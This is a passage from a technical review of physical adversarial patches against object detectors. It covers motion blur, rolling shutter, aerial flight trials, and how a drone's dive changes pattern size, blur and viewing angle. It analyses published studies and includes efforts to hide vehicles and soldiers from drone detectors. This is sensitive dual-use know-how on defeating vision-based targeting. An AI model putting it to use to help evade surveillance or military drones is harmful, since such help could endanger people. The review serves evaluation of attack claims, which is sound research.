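where *p* is the length of one light-dark cycle in pixels, measured along the direction of movement. The formula has the same form as the one for averaging within a pixel, with the smear in place of the pixel's width. A cycle 8 pixels long keeps 90% of its contrast when the blur is 2 pixels long, 64% at 4 pixels and 30% at 6. At 8 pixels it vanishes, because every pixel then receives one complete cycle. With a 12-pixel blur, about 21% of the contrast returns, but with light and dark swapped.

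Motion blur is less destructive than shrinking the image because it removes detail only along the direction of movement. A camera that moves horizontally smears vertical stripes together but leaves long horizontal stripes intact except at their ends. In the example of the panel that moves 20 centimetres, blotches 20 centimetres across keep roughly 64% of their contrast along the line of movement and all of it at right angles. In a straight approach, the image smears outwards from the centre of expansion, so lines that radiate from that point survive while rings around it fade.

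These figures measure contrast and do not predict success rates, because a detector may depend on details that survive or on details that disappear. Shao found that a slight blur nearly halved a patch's success rate, but this does not settle the question. That blur acted in every direction, unlike motion blur, and it removed single-pixel detail that a distant camera wouldn't record anyway.

### Vibration, rolling shutter and dim light

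Vibration moves the image back and forth, and the image spends more time near the ends of each swing than in the middle, so the blurred picture resembles two overlapping copies. This can remove more contrast than steady movement over the same length. If the image swings through 6 pixels from end to end and the exposure lasts a whole number of swings, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels keeps about 3% of its contrast, compared with 30% for steady movement. When the exposure is much shorter than one swing, frames taken near a turning point are sharp, while those taken in mid-swing are blurred.

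Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the sensor's rows one after another. A moving object then appears in a slightly different place in each row, so a square leans to one side. If a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read 720 rows, it reads the 36 rows that cover the panel in 1 millisecond. The camera that turns at 20 degrees per second shifts the image by only a quarter of a pixel in that time. Fast vibration can distort the image more. At 200 swings per second, the image completes four swings while the sensor reads one frame, so straight edges become wavy. The panel covers only a fifth of a wave, so it may lean one way in one frame and the other way in the next.

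A shorter exposure reduces blur but not rolling-shutter distortion, which comes from the delay between rows. This distortion makes a pattern lean but preserves its detail, and it resembles the geometric distortions that attackers already include in EOT. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) exploits the rolling shutter by shining flickering light on a sign so that the camera records coloured stripes. The team tested this attack at about 10, 20 and 30 km/h, but the results don't carry over to printed patterns, which don't flicker.

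Light affects blur through the exposure time. If the lens opening and signal amplification stay the same, a camera needs twice the exposure when the light halves, which doubles the smear. A camera that uses 1/1000 of a second in bright sun would need 1/50 of a second with a twentieth of the light, which is the difference between the two columns of the table. A camera that films 30 frames per second cannot expose a frame for longer than 1/30 of a second. If that is too short, it has to amplify the signal, which adds noise, or accept a darker picture. Two cameras that film the same patch at dusk may therefore degrade it differently, one mostly with blur and the other mostly with noise.

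### Blur can also hide the object

A few pixels of blur should damage an adversarial pattern's details before the much larger outline of the truck, so light blur should help the detector. Heavier blur also damages the edges, wheels and windows that the detector relies on, so it may miss the truck with or without the pattern.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector misses an unpatched truck in 10% of sharp images and 55% of blurred ones, and a patched truck in 70% of sharp images and 80% of blurred ones. The patch adds 60 percentage points to the miss rate in sharp images but only 25 in blurred ones, so blur weakens the attack. The patched truck's miss rate alone would suggest the opposite, because it rises with blur. Measuring the patch's effect therefore requires testing an unpatched truck under the same blur.

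Blur chosen to mislead a classifier can cause errors without a patch. Guo and colleagues searched for movements of the object and background that would make image classifiers mislabel ordinary pictures, and found some that produced natural-looking motion blur. Because they searched for the worst case, their results don't show how often ordinary blur causes errors, but they do show that an error in a blurred image doesn't necessarily come from the patch.

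### Toy cars with printed patches

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect detectors that view cars from above, includes the most direct test of whether motion blur stops an ordinary printed patch from working. Driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous, so the researchers put printed patches on three palm-sized cars with pull-back motors. The cars moved while the camera stayed still.

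They compared the original YOLOv3 detector with a version fine-tuned on images of one street and another trained with their ARMOR method to resist patches. The table gives the average confidence with which each detector found the cars. The usual threshold for a detection is 0.50.

| Scene | Patch | Original detector | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size cars on the street | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
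| Full-size cars on the street | Printed | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Toy cars with motion blur | None | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Toy cars with motion blur | Printed | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The patch lowered the original detector's confidence by 0.81 on the blurred toy cars, almost exactly as much as on the full-size cars. That detector found the unpatched toys with a confidence of 0.92, so blur alone cannot explain the misses. This is good evidence that a patch can still work under some motion blur. The attackers had also optimised the pattern for smoothness so that it would work at low resolution, and broad shapes withstand blur better for the same reason.

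The test does not show how much blur weakens a patch. The two scenes differ in much more than blur, and the team did not report results for toy cars standing still. The study also does not give the toys' speed, the exposure time or the length of the smear, so the blur could have been slight or severe. Even at one metre per second, a 7-centimetre toy smears over the same share of its length as a 4.5-metre car at about 230 km/h with the same exposure. The team also did not test a random patch on the toys, so part of the drop may come from covering the roof.

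The confidence averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.29, roughly what would result if it were near 0.9 in one case out of eight and near zero in the rest. The patch probably failed completely on occasion instead of weakening evenly.

Blur can also make a detector less sure of unpatched objects, which may have happened to the ARMOR-trained detector. Its confidence in unpatched toy cars was 0.65, much lower than that of the other two detectors, and Wang and colleagues suspect blur because the training images contained none. Its confidence in patched cars was 0.59, far above that of the other two. The patch lowered its confidence by only 0.06, partly because its confidence was already lower without the patch.

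Tests with a moving target also don't fully show the effect of a moving camera. When only the car moves, the road behind it stays sharp, but a turning or shaking camera blurs the whole frame. The same study includes footage from a drone that moved over a car park, with some camera shake. In that footage, a patch reduced the original detector's confidence from 0.78 to 0.04, while a random patch reduced it only to 0.66. However, the team added the patches digitally, so the camera's movement did not blur them as it would have blurred printed patches.

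### A patch that needs blur to work

Motion blur usually weakens an attack, but TPatch uses it as a trigger. Zhu and colleagues designed patches that do nothing in a sharp image and mislead the detector when a particular blur appears. To cause the blur, they aimed ultrasound at the camera's motion sensors. The sensors registered movement that was not there, and the image stabiliser blurred the picture by correcting for it.

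In one study, researchers filmed printed patches from a small self-driving vehicle and reported the attack's success in the best run of 150 consecutive frames. In the main road test, at 5 km/h, a stop sign with a patch went undetected in every frame of that run when the ultrasound was on. Under similar ultrasound, a stop sign without a patch went undetected in only 3.3% of frames. A patched sign without ultrasound went undetected in 0.6%, averaged over three driving speeds. Neither the blur from the ultrasound nor the patch was therefore enough alone. Most studies of movement lack this comparison.

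Enough of a pattern can survive blur to mislead a detector, provided the designer knows what the blur will be. In simulation, the patches were 48 pixels wide and the blur swung the image 8 pixels to either side. Patches optimised for other directions and for strengths between 4 and 16 pixels each succeeded in more than 88% of images. But one patch that worked in 97% of images with a strong blur at 45 degrees worked in none with an equally strong blur at 135 degrees. The team had trained this patch not to work under the wrong kind of blur, so an ordinary patch need not be as sensitive to direction.

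The study also includes a rare measurement of blur from a moving vehicle. The team drove at 40 to 60 km/h in low light and compared the images with simulated radial blur, which spreads outwards from a centre as it would in a straight approach. A simulated blur strength of about 0.02 matched best. If that number is the length of the smear divided by its distance from the centre, a point 300 pixels from the centre smears over 6 pixels. The estimate is plausible, because the approach formula also gives 0.02 for a car at 50 km/h, an exposure of a thirtieth of a second and objects about 23 metres away.

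At that strength, blur never triggered the patches by accident. At a strength of 0.1, which Zhu and colleagues equate with 200 to 300 km/h, it did so in 5.2% of images. These figures measure how often a blur of the wrong shape activated a patch designed to respond to a different one, not how often an ordinary patch survives blur.

The team tested speeds of 5, 10 and 15 km/h with the ultrasound on. In the best 50 frames, the stop sign stayed hidden 100% of the time at every speed. The success rate over 150 frames was lower at 15 km/h, which the team attributes to the smaller number of frames. The frame count supports this explanation, because at that speed the vehicle covers the test distance in a little over three seconds, enough for only about 100 frames at 30 per second. The lower rate therefore doesn't show how blur affects the attack. Drives on brick, straight asphalt and through a junction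 rarely triggered the patches by accident, and the team noted that strong shaking came in brief jolts between long steady stretches.

### Walking people and slow cars

Movement can also affect a patch without much blur. In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) computed a clothing pattern for pedestrians who walk, run, hop and leap through reconstructed street scenes. They modelled changes in pose, position and light, as well as obstruction by other objects, but not blur. Against YOLOv5, the pattern hid the person in 77% to 89% of simulated images, depending on the movement. In a separate test, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 59.8% when the team optimised a pattern without the movement, so preparing for changes of pose helped.

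Running scored slightly higher than walking, 79.1% against 77.3%. A real runner would blur more, but there is no reason to expect that to affect the simulated results. FABAttack, one of the rival designs, was meant for people under motion blur, but this comparison cannot show whether designing for blur helps.

The team also filmed a real person walking in the printed clothing. The detector found the person in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% in very dim light at close range. With an older design, AdvReal, detection fell from 94.1% by day to 80.3% at night. Darkness lengthens exposures, adds noise and changes colours at the same time, and it seems to have weakened the newer pattern but made the person wearing AdvReal harder to find. Without night footage of a person in ordinary clothes, it is impossible to say how much of either change came from blur.

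Attackers can include blur in the optimisation. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) added blur to EOT to imitate camera shake, along with changes of resolution. Their hiding attack succeeded in 96.5% of 824 frames of printed speed-limit signs, filmed from a car at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. This is a weak test of blur because sunlight allows short exposures. At 25 km/h and ten metres from the sign, a point 300 pixels from the centre of expansion would move about a fifth of a pixel during an exposure of 1/1000 of a second.

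In an even slower road test, from *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a phone in a car moving at about 7 km/h filmed a person standing still with an A4 patch on the chest. The detector missed the person with the patch but detected the same person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held blank paper. The blank paper usefully controls for the effect of covering the body, but there is hardly any blur at walking pace in daylight. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) sorts its footage by whether the car was stationary or moving, so the effect of blur again can't be separated from everything else that changes when a car drives.

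Speed is a poor measure of blur for the same reason. A faster car appears in fewer frames at each distance, and the length of its smear also depends on the exposure time, which none of these road tests varied on its own. To isolate blur, an experimenter would repeat the same movement at several exposure times, use filters to keep the brightness constant, and film an unpatched object, a plain panel and the patch each time. None of these studies did that, so they don't show how long the smear must be before an ordinary printed patch stops working.

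## Do printed patterns work when filmed from real aircraft?

Printed patterns have worked in some of the few trials filmed from the air and failed completely in others. In 22 videos from flights over a Californian desert, no patch had its intended effect in any frame. Over a car park, another team's patches lowered a detector's confidence in three parked cars, by a quarter for one car and by four-fifths for another.

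Simulations and laboratory tests usually vary one or two conditions at a time, while in flight they all vary together. Flight trials are closer to real use, but when a pattern fails, researchers can rarely tell why.

### RAND's desert flights

Hartnett and colleagues at RAND drove a Jeep around a property in Kern County, California, while a hired photographer filmed it with a drone. Most of the footage came from 400 feet (122 metres). In some videos the drone climbed or descended, and in some it flew forwards and down towards the Jeep. Bright sun caused glare, the Jeep threw up dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the Jeep.

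The main patches were squares of matt paper, 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide. The team fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They ran the footage through four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the others were also trained on satellite images, on pictures taken from aircraft, or on drone images of a military vehicle in the Californian desert. The team had computed each patch against one of these four versions, so every printed patch was tested on the model it was made for. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

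They then checked whether they had made a mistake. A patch added digitally to the desert footage worked. When they photographed printed patches up close with a phone, the detector reported several objects that were not there, whereas a photo of a bare white wall produced none. But when they stuck several patches on the Jeep and photographed it with a phone, the patches no longer produced false objects. That photo wasn't taken from an aircraft, so altitude can't be the whole explanation.

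The patches were also designed to increase the detector's total error rather than specifically to hide a truck. In practice, this attack fills the patch with false objects and sometimes suppresses real ones nearby. In digital tests on the desert-trained model, the smaller patch cut mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.14, while a random patch of the same size left it at 0.71. But average recall, the share of real vehicles that the detector draws a box around, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Recall also counts low-scoring boxes, so the patch may have hidden some vehicles, but false objects probably caused much of the drop in mean average precision.

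Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody trying to hide a Jeep would put a patch meant to create false detections on its roof, because those detections would reveal the Jeep's location. They put it there so that the Jeep would carry it past many backgrounds. The flights are therefore good evidence that these patches could not create false detections when filmed from the air, but weaker evidence about patches designed to lower a detector's score for the vehicle itself.

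### Did the desert patches have a fair chance?

The main objection to the trial is that the team made seven of its eight patches without EOT. The background image changed at every step of the optimisation, but the patch never changed in size, angle or brightness. Yuan and Zhang found that patches made without EOT almost never worked away from their original view, so the failure of these seven is unsurprising.

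The team replies that the eighth patch, optimised at random sizes, did no better. But the optimisation covered only widths from 80 to 320 pixels, which weakens this reply. If the drone's camera had an 84-degree field of view, like the one in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the printed patch would be about 11 pixels wide from 400 feet in a frame 1,920 pixels across. The drone would have to come within about 16 metres for the patch to reach 80 pixels. A longer lens would make the patch appear larger, but not seven times larger. The optimisation therefore left out the sizes at which the patch appeared in most of the footage, and it did not include rotation, tilt or changes of light.

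The team also suspects that the patch's scale contributed to the failure. Its digital resizing test supports this, since a slightly smaller patch stopped working. But optimising the patch at the right size might not have helped, because a patch 11 pixels across can show at most five or six light-dark cycles, which may be too little detail for any pattern to work.

The trial had other weaknesses. The team judged many results by eye, tried only one attack method and used poor detectors. The satellite-trained model had a mean average precision of 0.05 on its own test images, compared with 0.22 for the baseline model that the dataset's publishers released. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that physical patch attacks on overhead detectors are harder to carry out than earlier work suggested, though not impossible, and that an attacker would have to show some advantage over ordinary camouflage,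 which is simpler.

### Car patches filmed from a building and a drone

Du, Chen and colleagues had more success in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They wanted to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained on overhead pictures and had full access to. One design was a roof patch measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car so that a driver could park between them without altering the vehicle.

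The team used a drone only for the car park, which they filmed from a fixed height of 60 metres. They filmed the other site, a side street, from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up. In each place they took several hundred photographs and used them to optimise a patch, with random changes in size, rotation, brightness and contrast. They then printed the patch and filmed it on their own cars in the same place. They therefore tested each patch on the detector and in the surroundings it was made for, and at roughly the intended size in the image.

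They measured success by the detector's objectness score. The table gives each car's average score with the patch as a percentage of its average score without it, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Camera | Car | Conditions | Score with roof patch | Score with ground strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 40 m | Grey | Parked, sun | 25.1% | 42.9% |
| Building, 40 m | Grey | Parked, shade | 25.5% | Not tested |
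| Building, 40 m | Grey | Moving, sun and shade | 34.3% | Not tested |
| Building, 40 m | White | Parked, sun | 28.5% | 74.8% |
| Building, 40 m | White | Parked, shade | 19.7% | Not tested |
| Building, 40 m | White | Moving, sun and shade | 28.6% | Not tested |
| Drone, 60 m | Grey | Parked, sun | 50.9% | Not tested |
| Drone, 60 m | White | Parked, sun | 74.6% | Not tested |
| Drone, 60 m | Blue | Parked, shade | 20.8% | Not tested |

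From the building, the roof patch lowered the score by 66% to 80% in every condition, and shade did not weaken it. Covering the roof probably accounts for only a small part of this drop. When the team digitally added random patterns of the same size to pictures of the street, the score fell by 29% on average, compared with 71% for the optimised patch.

The drone footage is less convincing. In the digital test on the car park, a random pattern lowered the score by 51%. The printed patch lowered the grey car's score by 49% and the white car's by 25%, so for two of the three cars it did no better from the air than a random pattern did digitally. The two measures are calculated slightly differently, and a printed random pattern might have done worse than a digital one, but the team did not test one from the air. The blue car's score fell by 79%, but it was the only car filmed in the shade, and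 it had scored visibly lower than the others even without a patch.

The grey and white cars, parked in the sun, kept at least about twice as much of their score when filmed from the drone as when filmed from the building. The extra height could be the reason, but the car park also had its own patch, a different camera and rows of neighbouring cars, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

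A car can score lower and still be detected. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector's threshold is 0.5. At 74.6% of its normal score, the car would average 0.67 and the detector would usually still find it. At 20.8%, it would average 0.19 and usually go undetected. But a car that scores 0.9 in half of the frames and almost nothing in the rest would be detected half of the time, even though its average of about 0.45 is below the threshold. The 1,084 car-park frames with patches also amount to only about 43 seconds of video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

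### The same measurements in a second paper

Woo and Lee report the same physical measurements as Du and colleagues, so the two sets of results count only once as evidence. The measurements cover printed patches on grey, white and blue cars at 40 and 60 metres, with scores between 19.7% and 74.8% of normal. The caption of Woo and Lee's results table cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven values match. Woo and Lee's frame counts, 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park, also equal the totals of Du and colleagues' figures. Woo and Lee's digital experiments on weather and smoothness are separate.

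The overlap has already affected how other researchers read the evidence. Shrestha and colleagues cite Du's team as showing that the attack works in the physical world, but they also cite Woo and Lee, along with RAND, as two independent studies suggesting a gap between digital and physical results. The same car footage is therefore used to support both claims. The footage does support a gap for the ground strips, which lowered scores by 81% digitally but by only 57% and 25% when printed. Woo and Lee suggest that ground strips are sensitive to small placement errors and changes of viewpoint, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

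### A printed decal on model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues did not use an aircraft either. They printed a small version of their measured-ink decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from nearly overhead, indoors and on a driveway. They took 24 pairs of pictures in three kinds of light, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal. Allowing for scale, 21 of the pairs corresponded to altitudes within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. The detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in every picture from those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

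Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero. If the rate is *p* and the pictures are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team calculated the highest rate at which 21 straight failures would still have a 5% chance:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/21}=0.133$$

The decal's true success rate could therefore be as high as 13.3%, so the test does not rule out the 12.1% that the team gives for near-overhead views in its simulation. If the true rate were 12.1%, about one in fifteen such tests would still produce 21 failures out of 21. The test is even weaker because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one observation would raise the upper limit to about 35%.

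RetinaNet was also a poor choice for detecting an effect, although the team had little alternative. Across all the simulated views, the decal made RetinaNet miss 5.1% of vehicles, and an ordinary cargo marking made it miss 3.4%. At 5.1%, 21 pictures would produce about one miss, so a count of zero would be common even if the printed decal worked as well as the simulated one. The decal had worked much better against segmentation models, but SegFormer-B0, which the team had optimised it against, outlined the undecorated model vehicles well enough in only 5 of the 24 pairs, too few for a test.

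The decal also barely changed the detector's confidence, lowering the score by 0.024 on average, mostly because of a single camera position. The only success was in one of the three pairs that the team had excluded because they corresponded to altitudes below 19 metres. In that pair, the score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. This fits the simulated result that the decal works best at close range, but it is a single picture. The team estimates that it would take on the order of 100 pairs to distinguish a 12.1% rate from zero.

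Attacks have also worked well in other tests on scale models. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), printed camouflage on a 1:18 model car succeeded 66% to 73% of the time against three families of detectors, at various angles and distances. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports strong effects for most of the model aircraft tested. Tests on scale models can reproduce the apparent size and viewing angle of a distant vehicle, but not the haze, the drone's vibration or the way sunlight falls on a full-size painted roof.

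### Printed clothing filmed by a drone

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed full-coverage clothing patterns to hide soldiers from a drone's person detector while still looking like military camouflage to people. Their method generates a pattern, renders it on a moving three-dimensional figure in different poses, sizes and light, and adjusts it until the detector no longer draws an accurate box around the person. They printed the result on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone as the pose, angle and distance changed. A frame counted as a success if the detector did not find the person.

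The team reports that the clothing remained effective against five detectors, but gives the drone results only as a chart, without the altitude or the number of frames. It also reports no footage of the same person in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of the missed detections the pattern caused.

The digital results are easier to interpret. A pattern optimised against the detector Faster R-CNN hid the person from it 93.0% of the time. Two older patterns did so less than 4% of the time, so brightly patterned clothing alone does not defeat Faster R-CNN. Another detector, SSD, missed the person 31% to 49% of the time with each of the four rival patterns, which suggests that a good part of the new pattern's 78.4% success rate against SSD reflects that detector's weakness. Without training at several sizes, the rate against Faster R-CNN fell to 59.0%.

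The optimisation used camera elevations of only 2 to 18 degrees. At 18 degrees, a drone 50 metres away is about 15 metres above the person, so it films mostly the front, back or sides of the body. The digital results therefore do not cover a drone filming steeply downward. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) describes a patterned umbrella that has also fooled real drones, but that attack draws a following drone closer and does not hide anyone.

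### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how difficult each team's task was. Du and colleagues needed a patch to work in one place, from one height, on a handful of cars. Shrestha and colleagues wanted one decal to work on different vehicles and at many altitudes, a requirement that had already greatly weakened the attack in their simulation. RAND's patches were filmed in a desert from a moving drone, and they appeared in the image at a size they hadn't been designed for.

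The patches also differed in how many pixels they covered. Du and colleagues' drone carried a 24-millimetre lens and a sensor about 24 millimetres wide, so from 60 metres the frame took in roughly 59 metres of ground. The roof patch would have been about 39 pixels long in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, compared with about 11 for RAND's patch under the lens assumed earlier. RAND's printed sheet was about 50% larger, so the sheet's size was not the problem. More pixels don't guarantee success, though. Shrestha and colleagues' simulated decal was at least 23 pixels wide in every overhead view and still had almost no effect on detectors.

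Access to the model can help an attacker a lot when a pattern works, but RAND's patches failed even against the models they were made for. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a hull patch restricted to printable colours made two YOLO detectors miss 18% and 23% of uncrewed boats when the attacker knew the model. A transformer-based model that the attacker had not used missed only 5% to 8%. Each rate comes from fewer than 40 images. The effectiveness of Yan and colleagues' digital pattern fell from 93.0% against Faster R-CNN to 40.3% against YOLOv3.

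Related models share more weaknesses. *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Samridha Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, 2023) digitally added patches to drone images. A patch made for the small version of YOLOv5 hid 78% of the cars from that model, and 69% and 79% from two copies of the large version. A defender who knows only which family of detector a drone uses may therefore still have a reasonable chance, at least with digital patches. The team left printed tests to later work.

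The trials also disagree partly because they defined success differently. Du and colleagues counted any fall in the score, Shrestha and colleagues required the detector to lose the vehicle, and RAND looked mainly for false objects. Under Shrestha and colleagues' stricter rule, the attack on the white car in the car park would probably count as a failure in most frames, even though the car's score fell by a quarter. But the die-cast test would not count as a success even under Du and colleagues' measure, because the scores there hardly fell.

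None of these teams reports filming a printed control pattern, such as random noise, from an aircraft. That omission could matter a great deal for trucks. In digital tests by Samridha Shrestha's team, the small YOLOv5 model's average precision for trucks fell from 46% to 14% when a patch of random noise covered 30% of the box around the truck, and to 3% with the optimised patch. Random noise alone thus produced about three-quarters of the optimised patch's effect for trucks, compared with less than a third for cars.

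## Why is a dive a harder test than a hovering camera?

A hovering camera films a pattern at roughly one size and from one direction, so a pattern that works in the first frame will probably work in most of the others. During a dive, the pattern grows many times larger in the image within seconds. The dive often begins with a turn, which blurs the image and can change the exposure. The pattern's designer also doesn't know which direction the drone will come from. The camera records more of the pattern's detail as it gets closer, which helps the designer, but the clearest views come last, when an error by the drone's software may no longer change where the drone hits.

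There appears to be no published trial of a camera filming a printed pattern throughout a full-speed dive. The argument that a dive is a harder test than a hovering camera therefore rests on geometry, fast flights without patterns, and slower approaches toward a pattern.

### A dive in numbers

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels flies straight at a one-metre-wide panel that faces it squarely. The camera moves at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and takes 30 frames per second, each with an exposure of 5 milliseconds. These numbers are illustrative, but small drones can fly that fast. In *Race Against the Machine*, Bosello, Aguiari and colleagues (2023) report a top outdoor speed of 179 km/h for an 870-gram racing drone they built.

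| Distance | Panel's width | Time to impact | Frames left | Time for the panel to grow by 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 5 pixels | 6.7 s | 200 | 0.70 s |
| 100 m | 10 pixels | 3.3 s | 100 | 0.35 s |
| 50 m | 20 pixels | 1.7 s | 50 | 0.18 s |
| 25 m | 40 pixels | 0.8 s | 25 | 0.09 s |

As the drone dives from 200 to 25 metres away, the panel grows from 5 to 40 pixels wide in 5.8 seconds, or 175 frames. A camera hovering 100 metres away would also take 175 frames in that time, but the panel would be about 10 pixels wide in every one.

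The last column uses the scale change at which RAND's digital patch stopped working, a reduction to 89.5% of its original size. A panel 100 metres away is 89.5% as wide in the image as one 89.5 metres away, and the drone covers the difference in 0.35 seconds. If a pattern that sensitive worked at 89.5 metres, it would have failed at 100 metres, about ten frames earlier. The whole approach contains nearly 19 changes of that size. RAND's patch was probably an extreme case, but an eightfold range of sizes is demanding even for a pattern designed to cope with changing distance. Wang and colleagues optimised a stop-sign pattern for a fourteenfold range, and it failed in the middle of that range.

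The percentage rate at which the panel grows in the camera's image depends on the drone's speed divided by its distance from the panel. The rate is the same for a drone 10 metres away approaching at 3 metres per second as for one 100 metres away approaching at 30 metres per second. A slow approach at close range can therefore reproduce the growth rate of a dive, although the panel covers many more pixels than it would from farther away.

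Most frames show a small object, as in a car's approach to a stop sign. The camera takes 100 frames while the panel grows from 5 to 10 pixels, 50 while it grows from 10 to 20, and only 25 while it grows from 20 to 40. This imbalance can distort an average success rate. Suppose a pattern hides a truck in 10%, 40% and 90% of the frames in those three stages. Its success rate is 30% over all 175 frames, but 47% if the three stages are given equal weight.

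A drone's computer can be fast enough to process every frame from its camera. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing drone with a camera that took 30 frames per second and a detector that needed about 16 milliseconds per image. At 30 metres per second, a drone with this equipment would travel one metre between frames and about half a metre while the detector processed each image.

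Detection software can also change the pattern's size abruptly. In *ISB-NMPC* (2026), an interceptor drone flew at a small, almost stationary target at up to 17 metres per second. As the target grew in the image, the software switched from modes labelled "HR" to one labelled "LR", which probably stand for high and low resolution. If such a switch halved the resolution, it would halve the pattern's width from one frame to the next, a much larger change than the one that defeated RAND's patch. The flight didn't include an adversarial pattern, so it doesn't show whether the switch would affect one.

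### Turning blurs the panel more than speed does

In the example, the drone moves 15 centimetres during each exposure, which hardly blurs a panel straight ahead. But a turn at 100 degrees per second smears the image by 8.7 pixels at any distance.

| Distance | Smear at the panel's edge from straight flight | Smear from turning, relative to the panel's width | Contrast left after turning |
|---|---|---|---|
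| 200 m | 0.002 pixels | 175% | 13%, with light and dark swapped |
| 100 m | 0.008 pixels | 87% | 14% |
| 50 m | 0.03 pixels | 44% | 71% |
| 25 m | 0.12 pixels | 22% | 92% |

*The last column is for the coarsest pattern that fits, a single light-dark cycle across the panel, smeared along the direction in which it varies.*

Even at 25 metres, turning smears the panel about 70 times as much as straight flight does. The blur is worst at long range, where the smear can be wider than the panel. A longer lens wouldn't help, because it enlarges the smear and the panel equally. Finer patterns generally lose more contrast than the table shows.

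At this rate, a drone takes 0.45 seconds, or about 14 frames, to turn its nose down by 45 degrees. A gentler turn at 30 degrees per second would leave more detail in each frame, with a smear of only 2.6 pixels, but it would take 1.5 seconds and blur 45 frames.

These figures assume that the target moves across the image as the camera turns. If the camera turns just enough to keep the target in the same place in the image, the target stays sharp and the background smears. A camera fixed to a quadrotor cannot always do this, because a quadrotor leans forward to accelerate and the camera leans with it. To allow for this lean, Azhari's team had to tilt the camera upwards by 15 degrees for the qualifying flights and by about 45 degrees for the faster final. If a drone leaned forward by 30 degrees in half a second, it would turn the camera at 60 degrees per second and smear a distant target by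 about 5 pixels. A stabilised mount would remove much of this movement.

The example assumes a turn of 100 degrees per second, but drones can turn much faster. Bosello and colleagues recorded rates of up to 20 radians per second, or about 1,150 degrees per second, which could smear the image by 100 pixels with the example's lens and exposure. However, their recordings include aerobatic manoeuvres, and a roll about the line of sight hardly moves an object in the centre of the picture. A drone that needs to keep its target in view would probably turn more gently. Azhari and colleagues adjusted the limits on their drone's rotation, among other settings, because badly timed turns made the camera lose sight of the racing gates.

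Vibration can also blur the image more than forward speed does. If shaking swings the camera through 0.2 degrees during the exposure, the image moves by 3.5 pixels. That is about a third of the panel's width at 100 metres but less than a tenth at 25 metres. Faster flight may increase the shaking through the motors and airflow, but the amount depends on the drone and the camera mount.

Turning and vibration blur both the truck and the pattern, but the drone's makers can prepare the detector for blur. Azhari and colleagues trained theirs on images with artificial motion blur and altered brightness and contrast.

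### One viewing angle, unknown in advance

When a drone flies straight at a fixed target, its line of sight follows its flight path, so the viewing angle hardly changes. A drone that dives at 45 degrees towards a panel on a truck's flat roof views the panel at a nadir angle of 45 degrees from both 200 metres and 25 metres. Even if the drone aims at a point two metres from the panel, the angle changes by only about 3 degrees between those distances.

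A level flight over the truck changes the angle far more. If a drone starts 200 metres away horizontally at a height of 50 metres, the nadir angle falls from 76 degrees to zero by the time it is overhead. A dive is therefore an easier test than a fly-over in this respect. In a dive, the angle can stay almost constant even if the truck is moving, provided the truck holds its speed and direction and the drone flies straight to the point where they will meet. The angle changes if the truck turns, or if the drone keeps pointing at the truck's current position and so follows a curved path.

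The designer has to choose the pattern without knowing the viewing angle, because a drone may come from any side and dive steeply or at a shallow slant. The roof decal that Shrestha and colleagues simulated worked best from directly overhead and almost never worked at more than 50 degrees from vertical. A drone descending at 30 degrees below the horizontal would see the decal at 60 degrees from vertical throughout the dive. More pixels would not correct for an angle the decal wasn't designed for.

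Averaging over directions hides this problem. Suppose a pattern always works from half of all directions and never from the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, but it hides the truck throughout some dives and not at all in others, rather than in half the frames of every dive. Researchers who film from a fixed height can choose the camera's position in advance, but someone who puts a pattern on a truck can't control where the drone's camera will be.

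The nadir angle does change before the dive, falling as the drone flies level towards the truck. But the panel is smallest in the image during this approach, and the turn into the dive can blur the last of these views, so even a pattern that works from many angles may have little effect at this stage.

### Sky, ground and exposure

The turn into a dive can also change the exposure. In level flight, bright sky may fill half of a forward-facing camera's frame, so automatic exposure lets in less light, which darkens the ground. When the nose drops, the sky leaves the frame and the camera lengthens the exposure. If the exposure goes from 2 to 6 milliseconds, the same turn at 100 degrees per second would smear the image by 10.5 pixels instead of 3.5. The ground would also look up to three times brighter within a few frames, not counting any change in the signal's amplification. A hovering camera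 that points straight down has no sky in its frame, so it avoids this change.

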